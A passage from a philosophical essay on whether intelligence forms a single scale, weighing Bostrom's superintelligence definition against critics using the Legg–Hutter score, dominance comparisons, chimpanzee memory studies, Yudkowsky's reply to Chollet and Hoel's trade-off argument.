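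Bostrom writes as if there were a scale. He describes a machine that starts far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", draws level with it, and later overtakes humanity as a whole. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers goes further and builds a scale into his definition, which requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But Bostrom's definition compares machines with humans in separate domains, and one could check each domain separately. A reader can therefore agree with the critics that no scale exists and still reject their conclusion.

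### Complaints about the human level

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard.

The standard for machine intelligence shifts because people revise it whenever machines reach it. Chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect, but after computers mastered it, people decided that playing chess well was not enough. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add that the standard also moves because better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To avoid this, the report compares machines with experts who have only the technology of 2010. Bostrom's threshold, set in the early twenty-first century, works the same way. Fixing a date and a list of tasks in advance seems to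 answer the complaint that the standard moves.

It is hard to remove the vagueness from an overall score for a mind, because someone has to list the types of task, decide how much each one matters, measure performance and combine the results. They might also want a rule that gives a low score to any mind that is very bad at something important, however well it does elsewhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a scoring method, "Model X", that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

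*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), divides human cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and averages a system's scores across them. OpenAI's GPT-4 gets 27% and GPT-5 gets 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the average with a formula that penalises imbalance, so that strength in one domain cannot make up for failure in another. It gives GPT-5 about 24% from the same domain scores.

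Chilson and Schwitzgebel also ask why humans should be the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence, though they are bad at spelling. People learn languages easily but have very small working memories and find abstract logic difficult, so a test built around human abilities rewards what our species happens to be good at. People would also fail in most environments. They cannot detect electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. A dolphin that called them stupid for this would be as unfair as a person who put a language model's server in a desert without power and called the model stupid.

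This is a good objection to using humans to define intelligence in general, but it is weaker against Bostrom, who is concerned with tasks that matter to people. A chess player who wonders whether she will lose to a program has good reason to compare it with herself, even though she is not the natural standard for chess.

A scale might still exist if one underlying ability drove performance on every task. Many psychologists believe in something like this, a *general factor*, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel side with the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people have several more specific abilities. They doubt that seeing objects in a cluttered room and solving verbal puzzles depend on the same ability. They add that language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, which does not make them as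 capable as humans in general. Researchers also find a general factor when they compare AI systems, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the share of variation it explains fell from 92% to 77% as the systems improved.

Even a strong general factor of intelligence in humans would not settle how to rank other minds. Height and weight are correlated in people, but we can't use that correlation to decide whether a giraffe is bigger than a hippopotamus, since the giraffe is taller and the hippopotamus is heavier.

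### The Legg–Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid arbitrary weights by deriving them from mathematics. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
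- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
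- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits, about one in a million. The weights must be unequal because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but gives 58 when k is 5. Almost everyone would call 58 the less intelligent guess.

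By this measure, Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It plays superb chess, but chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one, so it has a small weight. Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. A crude program that records which actions have earned reward after each observation would score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI. An agent's exact score is also impossible to compute, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program.

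Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, use the score to argue that there is a "continuum of intelligence" with AIXI at the far end. If they are right, the critics' second premise is false.

However, the score gives almost no weight to the tasks people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. If describing chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros. Running a hospital would surely take more bits to describe than chess, so the most it could add would be even smaller.

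The score also depends on the reference computer. Switching to a different one changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected that number to be small for any reasonable choice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unreasonable choice can badly distort the score. Their argument can be illustrated with a world that gives the maximum reward to an agent as long as it does nothing, and no reward ever again once it does anything. One can design a reference computer on which this world has such a short description that it gets nearly all the weight in the score. An agent that does nothing then gets almost the highest possible score. A similar design can give almost the highest score to any other behaviour that a computer can produce, and can give AIXI almost the lowest.

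Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective". They agree that such a reference computer is unnatural, but they know of no principled rule that excludes it. One attempt to single out the natural computers mathematically failed, and requiring a computer to be easy to simulate on a standard one still leaves the standard to be chosen. Hutter helped both to invent the score and to prove that it depends on an arbitrary choice, which strongly supports what Chilson and Schwitzgebel say about weights.

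Genewein and colleagues do not rely heavily on the score, and say they do not use it literally. They note that one could limit the tasks to those of human interest, and that real systems may be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. They define artificial superintelligence as outperforming large groups of human experts on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity", which is a condition on performance across many tasks rather than on a single score.

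### Comparing minds without weights

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning even if critics of the linear model are right that no single scale exists. Playing center field in baseball takes many skills, including running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting hard. The post's author is far worse than every major-league center fielder at all of them, so he knows they are better center fielders than he is without having to decide how much throwing matters compared with running.

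This kind of comparison uses *dominance*. One mind dominates another if it does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. Suppose that a human and two machines have these scores:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 77.5 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

System B dominates the human, so it has a higher average under any weights. System A has the highest unweighted average but does not dominate B or the human. If task 4 carries a share w of the total weight, A's weighted average is 90(1 − w) + 40w, or 90 − 50w. A falls behind B when w passes 0.6 and behind the human when w passes 0.8.

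A's position also depends on how the examiners mark the tests. Suppose they re-mark task 4 so that 40 becomes 10, 50 becomes 200 and 60 becomes 210. Everyone still finishes that task in the same order, but with equal weights the totals are now 280 for A, 350 for the human and 390 for B, so A drops from first place to last. B still dominates the human, because dominance depends only on who does better at each task. The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition requires some way of judging the size of a lead, but only within each task.

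A definition based on dominance therefore avoids the objection. Kelly himself seems to understand superiority this way. He predicts that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He may be right, but his prediction would be false if someone built a machine that was better than people at everything they do. That is roughly what MIRI means by superintelligence, so if Kelly's prediction has a clear meaning, MIRI's definition does too.

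A commenter on the Princeton post objects that people know which skills make up center fielding but do not know what makes up intelligence. Establishing dominance, however, requires only a list of tasks and a way to judge performance at each, not a theory of what goes on inside a mind. The result depends on the list, since a machine that beats people at every task on it may be worse than them at the next task someone thinks of.

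That list cannot include every possible task. Leike and Hutter proved that if every computable environment is included, no agent dominates any other. For example, a grandmaster and a beginner would choose different moves in some chess position. Some environment leads to this position and then gives the maximum reward forever to a player who makes the beginner's move, and nothing to one who makes any other, so the beginner does better there. One can build such an environment for any two agents that behave differently, much as Legg built a sequence to defeat any given predictor. "All cognitive domains" therefore has to exclude these environments too.

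### What "virtually all" lets back in

Bostrom's definition is weaker than dominance, because "virtually all" allows exceptions. A machine might beat people in 99 domains out of 100. Most people would say it is better in virtually all domains if the exception is crossword puzzles, but they might not if the exception is "dealing with other people". Applying the definition therefore requires arbitrary choices about how much weight to give each exception, which dominance avoids.

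Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the worry that minds can't be ranked on a single scale in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. If one sibling composes better music and the other writes better novels, there is no obvious way to say which is smarter. But if one is better at a single thing and the other is better at two thousand things, they think it is "a little silly" to insist that the two are equal. Their argument requires only that AI will eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance, and does not depend on assigning exact intelligence levels to ChatGPT, a human and a fruit fly.

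The figure of two thousand depends on how finely one divides the skills, but the same point can be made without a particular count. In the example above, system A beats the human unless task 4 carries more than 80% of the weight. If every way of dividing the weight among the four tasks is equally likely, the probability that task 4 carries that much is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Treating all weightings as equally likely is also a choice, but anyone who wants to rank the human above A by a weighted average must defend putting more than 80% of the weight on a single task.

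Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that there will always be an equally plausible Model Y therefore seems right for close cases but not for lopsided ones. No sensible model ranks the human above B, and few rank the human above A.

Giving one skill far more weight than the others is sometimes correct. A pilot who is brilliant at navigation, weather and engines but cannot land is a bad pilot. This weighting isn't arbitrary, because passengers need the pilot to land. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly focus on skills of practical importance. That is reasonable for a book about the effects of AI, but it makes their claim less about intelligence as such.

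Counting domains can also fail to produce any ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, study how researchers combine several measures of AI performance into one ranking, and note that natural methods can lead to cycles. Suppose three systems score as follows:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| System Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| System R | 2 | 1 | 3 |

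P beats R on two tasks, R beats Q on two, and Q beats P on two. Requiring a near-unanimous win does not prevent such a cycle. With a hundred domains, a hundred systems can have scores such that each new system beats the one before it in 99 domains, yet the first beats the last in 99. This case is artificial, because each new system has to lose everything its predecessors had gained in one domain. Gordienko and colleagues identify conditions that rule out such cycles. One is that the systems can be arranged in a line so that, on each measure, one system scores highest and scores fall as one moves away from it in either direction.

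Cycles among machines, in which A is smarter than B, B is smarter than C, and C is smarter than A, matter for the idea that each generation of machines will be smarter than the last. They do not affect whether a particular machine is a superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition compares it only with humans.

### Growth without a single scale

Critics also accuse Bostrom of using "intelligence" in three senses: ability at all the cognitive tasks people perform, a single quantity that can rise and fall, and skill at prediction and planning. He argues that a machine better than people at all cognitive tasks would be better at designing AI, and then treats its intelligence as a quantity whose growth rate depends on its current level. There may be no such quantity if intelligence is a collection of abilities, and if it is a single quantity, a machine could have a lot of it and still be bad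 at designing AI.

The same critics say that Bostrom relies on the planning sense when he argues that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, such as making paperclips. They doubt that a machine better than people at moral reflection would keep such a goal. This criticism is less convincing than the charge about growth, because someone can be very good at reasoning about a moral view without being moved by it.

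Chalmers offered a way around this problem in "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", a passage from 2010, four years before Bostrom's book. He replaces intelligence with two specific capacities, G and H. G must be *self-amplifying*, meaning that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. H is a capacity people care about, and large enough increases in G must always produce some increase in H. If these conditions hold and nothing interferes, both G and H will grow far beyond human levels.

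For example, G might be programming ability and H might be some kind of scientific reasoning. If each system can build a successor that is 10% better at programming, the 49th successor will be more than a hundred times as good at it as the first system (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). The systems don't need to be good at science themselves, as long as they get better at building other systems that are.

Chalmers's version does not assume that anyone can rank whole minds, but it may still fail. Each successor might improve by less than the last. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%. Or programming ability might grow enormously while other abilities improve little. Chalmers regards how strongly abilities are correlated as an open question, though he suspects that enough of them are connected to make any explosion an interesting one. Critics of the linear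 model have good reason to press him on this, since their main point is that abilities can vary independently.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to be uneven in this way. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term *savant systems* for AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls well below them in others. She includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. To match a normal human, a chatbot would have to get worse at some things and better at others. Schneider warns that people who wait for humanlike AI before worrying about superintelligence may be caught off guard.

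Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the term *strange intelligence*, partly because many autistic people object to the "savant" stereotype. A familiar intelligence behaves as people do, or works by similar internal processes. Dogs are more familiar to people than octopuses are, and AI is stranger than either, because it did not evolve and has no body to feed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as its architecture differs from the human brain's.

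That prediction does not follow from the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. Systems A and B have the same number of dimensions, but only A has a weakness relative to the human. Whether real machines will be more like A or B depends on how they work and what their makers train them to do.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a stronger case when they discuss strange mistakes. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program labels it as something else entirely. If intelligence has many dimensions, such a mistake shows only that the program has a blind spot. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to another kind of mind, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. Some critics have nonetheless taken the programs' errors as proof that they understand nothing, and a program that mistook a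 strawberry for a toy poodle would indeed seem far below the human level if there were only one scale of intelligence.

An impressive result, such as a high score on an IQ test, does not show that a machine has the other abilities that usually accompany that result in people.

A system can fail in odd ways and still have great general ability. But MIRI's definition requires superiority in "all capacities", so even a weakness at recognising strawberries would rule out superintelligence.

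## What other animals show about intelligence and dominance

Critics of a single scale of intelligence point to species that can do things people can't. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point to chimpanzees and gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans, a somewhat cleverer relative. The two observations are compatible, because one species can control another without dominating it in the sense of doing at least as well in every domain.

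### The ladder and the tree

In his essay on The Technium, Kelly says that Bostrom's line of intelligence from small animal to genius repeats a mistake about evolution. Before Darwin, people pictured life as a ladder with humans at the top. Many still imagine fish turning into reptiles, then mammals, primates and humans, each a little smarter and more evolved than the one before. Kelly prefers a circular family tree that the biologist David Hillis based on DNA, with the earliest life at the centre and all living species on the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and people each descend from three billion years of unbroken reproduction, so in Kelly's words every living species is "equally evolved".

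He is right about the tree, but "equally evolved" describes how long a lineage has been evolving, not what its members can do. Cheetahs and tortoises are both on the rim, and cheetahs are faster. The tree would look the same even if one number captured every animal's intelligence. It refutes the idea that evolution has been climbing towards humans, but it doesn't show whether humans are smarter than other animals.

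Kelly also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the tree. He names eight animals, among them a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, and says that if intelligence had a single dimension, scientists should be able to rank them. They can't, because they have many measures for many kinds of thinking but no overall measure. The New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis agrees. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), a review of Bostrom's book, he writes that there is no useful measure or even definition of intelligence across animals.

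To show that humans are worse than other animals at something, Kelly needs an example of an animal that beats people at a mental task, not just the lack of a measure. Bostrom grants that such animals exist. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes him as saying that bats, for example, are better at interpreting sonar. But bats have equipment for sonar that people lack, so a task that humans and another animal can both attempt on the same touch screen is a fairer comparison.

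### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In 2007 the Japanese primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported such a contest. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appeared at random places on a screen. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. The shortest time is about what a person needs to move their eyes from the centre of the screen to the edge, so at that speed the player has to take in all the numerals at a glance.

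In a memory test using numerals, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% of trials right however briefly the numerals appeared. University students did about as well when the numerals appeared for 650 milliseconds, but got only about 40% right at 210 milliseconds, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. Matsuzawa told reporters that a memory like Ayumu's would help a wild chimpanzee arriving at a fig tree to notice both the ripe fruit and the high-ranking males it should avoid. Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reports that he suspected humans had lost this ability in exchange for language.

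The contest was unfair, because Ayumu had practised and the students had not. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice at the task, and they matched Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students who beat Ayumu. By then the story of the chimpanzee's superior memory had spread widely. The economist Collins (2024), in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, corrects his own 2012 blog post, "Chimps 1, Humans 0".

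Five numerals are not Ayumu's limit, however. Matsuzawa later reported that he could handle eight. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, turned the task into an online game to see whether any human could keep up. About 170 people played roughly 16,500 trials in a month. These are the scores when the numerals appeared for about 210 milliseconds:

| Player | Numerals shown | Trials correct |
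|---|---|---|
| Ayumu | 5 | about 80% |
| Ai, an older chimpanzee | 5 | 20–40% |
| Nine unpractised students | 5 | 20–40% |
| 66 of the best online players | 5 | within 5% of Ayumu |
| Best online player overall | 7 | 60%, in five trials |
| Ayumu | 8 | about 80% |
| Best online player at nine numerals | 9 | 18%, in 174 trials |

Roberts and Quillinan conclude that Ayumu still seems to be better than people. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, disagree, and see no evidence that any of his memory capacities exceeds that of people. The online game can't settle this. Half of its players completed no more than 24 trials, and practice was one of the strongest predictors of success, so players might have matched Ayumu after a few months of training. But the game was also easier than Ayumu's task, because its numerals always ran upwards from 1 without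 gaps. People can clearly catch up with him at five numerals, but none of these studies has shown that they can at eight.

Ayumu is also an unusual chimpanzee. Ai, who had learned to use symbols long before him, did no better than the unpractised students at the shortest display. Matsuzawa's *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) says that three young chimpanzees outperformed human adults at the numeral task, but that chimpanzees were worse at several other things, including imitation.

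Read and colleagues estimate that a chimpanzee can keep about two items in working memory, the information it holds in mind while using it, compared with about seven for a human adult. Part of their evidence comes from Bossou in Guinea, where chimpanzees crack nuts by putting them on one stone and hitting them with another. A quarter of the chimpanzees never learn, although they watch others succeed every day. Some of these put the nut on a stone but hit it with a fist, while others hit it with a stone but leave it on the ground. Read and colleagues think these animals can't keep three objects in mind at once.

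They suggest that Ayumu relies on something more like a photographic memory. That is a good reason not to say chimpanzees have better working memory than people. But it does not weaken Kelly's argument, which only requires Ayumu to be better than people at some mental task, whatever psychologists call the ability behind it.

### Hidden seeds and acorns

Kelly's example is the squirrel, which he says, without giving a source, can remember the exact location of several thousand acorns for years. Remembering many scattered hiding places is hard, and scientists once doubted that animals used memory at all to find their stored food, according to *Adding the neuro to cognition*, a review of research on food-storing birds. A bird might instead hide food in the kinds of spot it likes and later search the same kinds of spot.

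Russell Balda and Alan Kamil tested this explanation on Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow that stores pine seeds. They forced the birds to hide food in places the birds did not prefer. *Identifying signals of memory from observations of animal movements* reports that the nutcrackers still went back to those places, which a preference for certain spots can't explain. Memory is useful to these birds because they sometimes hide food as far as 32 kilometres from their home range, and flying far in search of somewhere familiar would waste energy.

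*Caching for where and what*, a study of squirrels, treats it as well established that animals that scatter their food can remember where they put it. It also proposes that storing each kind of food in its own area could make this easier, just as sorting a shopping list into fruit and vegetables makes it easier to remember. So Kelly is probably right that squirrels remember many of their hiding places. But none of this supports his claims that they remember "several thousand" or that they remember them "for years", and an animal that lives on its acorns over the winter would have little use for a memory that lasted much beyond it.

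Even remembering a large number of hiding places might be less impressive than it sounds. *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* argues that titmice mostly recognise a hiding place when they reach it rather than recalling it beforehand. Most people who have lived in a city for decades could recognise thousands of its street corners, even if they couldn't list them. A fair comparison with squirrels would test people in the same way and let them practise first, given what happened with Ayumu.

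The examples are therefore less certain than Kelly suggests, but he needs only one domain in which chimpanzees outperform people to show that humans do not dominate chimpanzees. If interpreting sonar counts as a cognitive domain, humans certainly don't dominate bats.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

Bostrom's argument about gorillas starts from humans' control over other apes, and Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees in much the same way. In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

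Chollet denies that intelligence is a superpower. If it were, he argues, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that people differ from one another far less than they differ from chimpanzees. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. It would be a mistake, he says, to conclude from the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets that no human could walk on the Moon.

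Yudkowsky asks of any argument against superhuman AI why it doesn't also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet writes, for instance, that every intelligence depends on its body, surroundings and culture, which limit it. Yudkowsky answers that this was true of chimpanzees too, and humans still became much smarter than chimpanzees. This is a good way to catch arguments that prove too much, but it gives no positive reason to believe there is another gap of that size above humans.

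Chollet also thinks that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a human's for being human, which is close to Kelly's view. He doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. Yudkowsky accepts that the part of the brain that controls movement might fail to adapt. But he expects that people at a console would learn to operate an octopus-like robot, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, neither of which their ancestors did. People, unlike octopuses, can also walk on the Moon. He tells critics who don't want to describe this as a difference in intelligence to "call it what you like".

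With that remark Yudkowsky stops defending a single scale and relies only on what humans can do to the world. An octopus may well be better than any person at coordinating eight arms, but that doesn't affect his argument.

MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* gives a reason to think that human abilities have a common source. Our ancestors didn't need theoretical physics, software engineering or heart surgery, so evolution can't have produced separate adaptations for each. A fairly small set of adaptations that chimpanzees lack must make all three possible. This argument seems right, but it doesn't show what those adaptations are for.

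### Elephants, mice and leopards

Davis objects that Bostrom has picked the one increase in intelligence that fits his argument. Bostrom says that a comparatively small growth in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans enormous power. Davis points out that brains had grown far more than that before humans appeared, without a similar gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to relate to people as people relate to mice. Davis asks what would happen if it related to people more as elephants relate to mice. Elephants have much bigger brains than mice, but they do not control how mice live.

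MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that Davis exaggerates several of Bostrom's claims, such as how close to omnipotent a superintelligence would be. This is fair, but the objection about elephants doesn't depend on those exaggerations.

Yudkowsky argues in his reply to Chollet that the brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years because each addition brought a bigger benefit than the last. However, natural selection favors apes that leave more surviving offspring, which they can do without gaining any control over other species.

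*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong that its author describes as "underinformed musings", looks beyond the single example of humans. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than the leopards and, in some places, lions that share their forests, yet they don't control these cats, which sometimes kill them. The author also knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest. The post concludes that some special difference divides humans from other animals, and that species on one side of the divide win against species on the other. The author considers it an open question whether a second divide separates people from future AI.

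This idea of a threshold would reconcile Bostrom with Davis. Extra brainpower might give a species little control until it can do some particular thing, and a great deal afterwards. One reader of the post suggests that for humans this was making weapons better than any animal's teeth or claws, and thinks that bows and arrows would have been enough. Another suggests shelter and stored food. We can infer very little from one past threshold about where the next one is, or whether there is one, so it is little help in forecasting the effects of AI.

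Another reader doubts that the smarter side usually wins even when two sides compete. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel will beat a cleverer one who can still swerve. Biologists use a similar model, the Hawk–Dove game, to explain why rival stags often back down instead of fighting to the death. But the model describes rivals who can seriously hurt each other, and a chimpanzee can't threaten a logging company with comparable harm.

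### The part culture played

Humans had large brains long before they had much control over the world. One reader of the LessWrong post quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Chapman believes that powerful technologies began to accumulate only in the last few thousand years, without people becoming innately smarter, and that the Industrial Revolution was almost certainly not the result of better brains.

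Another reader summarises a similar argument from *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich thinks humans owe their position to learning from one another, which lets useful techniques build up over many lifetimes. Most people today would soon die in the conditions their ancestors lived in unless local hunter-gatherers taught them how to survive, as European explorers discovered. Small groups that became isolated sometimes lost the ability to make complicated things such as boats, presumably without becoming less intelligent.

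The tests that Read and colleagues review fit this account. In one study, 105 children aged about two and a half did no better than 106 chimpanzees, most of them much older, at tasks about the physical world, but did much better at social tasks. If toddlers' main advantage is in dealing with other people, the small set of adaptations that MIRI has in mind may be largely for learning from others.

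One of Yudkowsky's examples also supports the cultural explanation. He says that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. He compares this with the larger gap between humans and chimpanzees. But people in 1517 had essentially the same brains as people in 2017, so the gap between them came entirely from accumulated knowledge.

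Individual intelligence still matters. Chimpanzees that grow up with human teachers, as Ai did, learn some numerals but not physics. Chapman's dates are also open to question. As a defender of Henrich points out on LessWrong, even early *Homo sapiens* had to cook or grind much of their food, and they learned how from each other. Bostrom's account also allows for culture, since he says the human advantage compounded over generations. His phrase "general intelligence" may be a poor description of the original advantage if a talent for copying and teaching mattered most.

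Chollet also makes the cultural argument. He says that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence, and takes this as a sign that much of it is stored in culture. Yudkowsky replies that a child's vision also fails to develop properly without light, but nobody thinks that light contains the ability to see. He adds that children always grew up among other people, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them.

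He also replies with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without any record of human games. It became far better than any human, even though players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations. This shows that a machine doesn't always need to inherit a culture. But Go has exact rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself on a computer. Someone who wants to learn which plants are poisonous can't practise that way. Self-play also left gaps in the knowledge of another Go program, KataGo, that a strong amateur could exploit.

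If humans dominate other animals mostly because of culture, AI might or might not gain a similar advantage over humans. One LessWrong reader expects AI to accumulate knowledge better than people do, because language models have already read far more than any person could, and programs can copy what they have learned instead of teaching it to each new generation. Another thinks a species either accumulates knowledge or does not. Humans already do, so on this view AI could only do it faster, and the gap between AI and humans could never be like the one between humans and chimpanzees.

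### Control without dominance

If Ayumu really is better than any human at remembering eight numerals, then humans do not dominate chimpanzees in the sense of being better in every respect. Yet his talent doesn't change the fact that people run the research institute where he lives, built the machine he plays on, and choose his rewards. It also doesn't affect how much forest people let wild chimpanzees keep.

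Dominance is therefore not necessary for control. MIRI's definition requires superiority in "all capacities", which is more than humans needed to control every other ape. The same may be true of Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest", depending on whose interest counts. The domains that matter to chimpanzees might include finding ripe figs, judging which branches will hold, and keeping track of who outranks whom in the group. Most people would do badly at some of these, but a few hunters with rifles could wipe out the group.

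Chimpanzees are probably smarter than leopards in most ways but still have to fear them, which suggests that being better at many tasks is not enough for control. Control seems to depend on being better at a few skills that affect everything else, such as making tools and weapons, working in large groups and passing on knowledge.

Uneven abilities are weaker grounds for reassurance than critics suggest. Kelly expects AI systems to be "extra-human" instead of superhuman. Humans are extra-chimpanzee in much the same sense. They can do many things that chimpanzees can't and may be worse at a few that chimpanzees do well, but this has not kept chimpanzees safe.

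A stronger party's weakness protects a weaker one only if the weaker one can exploit it or the stronger one needs help with it. People exploited KataGo's weakness because they could study the program and teach one another the trap, which chimpanzees can't do with humans. Being needed offers limited protection. Police and rescue teams rely on dogs because no person can match a dog's sense of smell. The dogs get food and shelter in return, but people still decide where they live, what they do and whether they breed.

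## Whether biological trade-offs rule out a mind that is best at everything

People control other animals without being better than them at everything. The American neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that nothing could be better at everything, because a body or mind that improves in one respect gets worse in another. He made the argument on his blog in 2017 and has updated it since.

### Hoel's superorganism

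Hoel imagines an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever does best there now. It would tolerate more heat than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and survive more than a tardigrade, a microscopic animal that can withstand freezing and drying out. It would also multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature is easy to define, but Hoel thinks it absurd to suppose that anyone could make one. He reasons about minds in the same way:

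1. An organism fitter than every other in every environment can be defined but not built.
2. Intelligence stands to problems as fitness stands to environments.
3. So a mind better than every other at every problem can be defined but not built.

He supports the first premise by arguing that adapting to one environment often, and perhaps always, makes an organism less fit for others. He thinks the same applies to brains and artificial neural networks, so adjusting one to suit a task makes it worse at some other task. He calls this a "no free lunch" principle, after a set of mathematical theorems, though he does not base his argument on the proofs.

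Hoel's evidence from AI was that no program in one set of experiments did well across a range of fairly similar computer games, and that networks trained for one task were notoriously poor at others. Single systems now do well at many tasks, as Hoel grants in his update. He expects to see AI as general as a human in his lifetime, but still considers superintelligence impossible.

Hoel's conclusion concerns a more capable mind than the one Bostrom defines. The superorganism has to beat every specialist at its specialty, and Hoel's impossible mind has to play perfect Go, factor enormous numbers and instantly pick out two matching pixels on a television screen. Bostrom's superintelligence only has to beat humans, so it could lose to a chess engine and still count if it beat the human world champion. The biological counterpart would be an organism that outdoes one particular species at whatever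 that species does, which is much less absurd than the superorganism.

Even so, under Good's and Yudkowsky's wordings, a superintelligence has to surpass the best person in each domain, and that person differs from one domain to the next. Physical trade-offs can make this hard for a human. For example, nobody has won both the 100 metres and the marathon at the Olympics, because sprinters need powerful muscles that tire quickly and marathon runners need light bodies that don't. A motorcycle is faster than both champions, and although its designers also face trade-offs, such as between acceleration and fuel consumption, all the designs they are choosing among can outrun people.

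*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post by a writer whom one reader calls Kaura, answers both Hoel and Kelly by arguing that human civilization is roughly a superorganism. People live almost anywhere on Earth and extract resources that no other animal can use. Tardigrades might outlast humans in a catastrophe, but people can clear a square kilometre of tardigrades if they want to, and tardigrades can't drive people out in the same way.

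This shows that humans have control, which is different from being fitter everywhere. People reached the sea floor by building submarines, without their bodies becoming better adapted to the deep sea. A mind that could write a specialised program for each new kind of problem might overcome its own limits in the same way.

### The Darwinian demon

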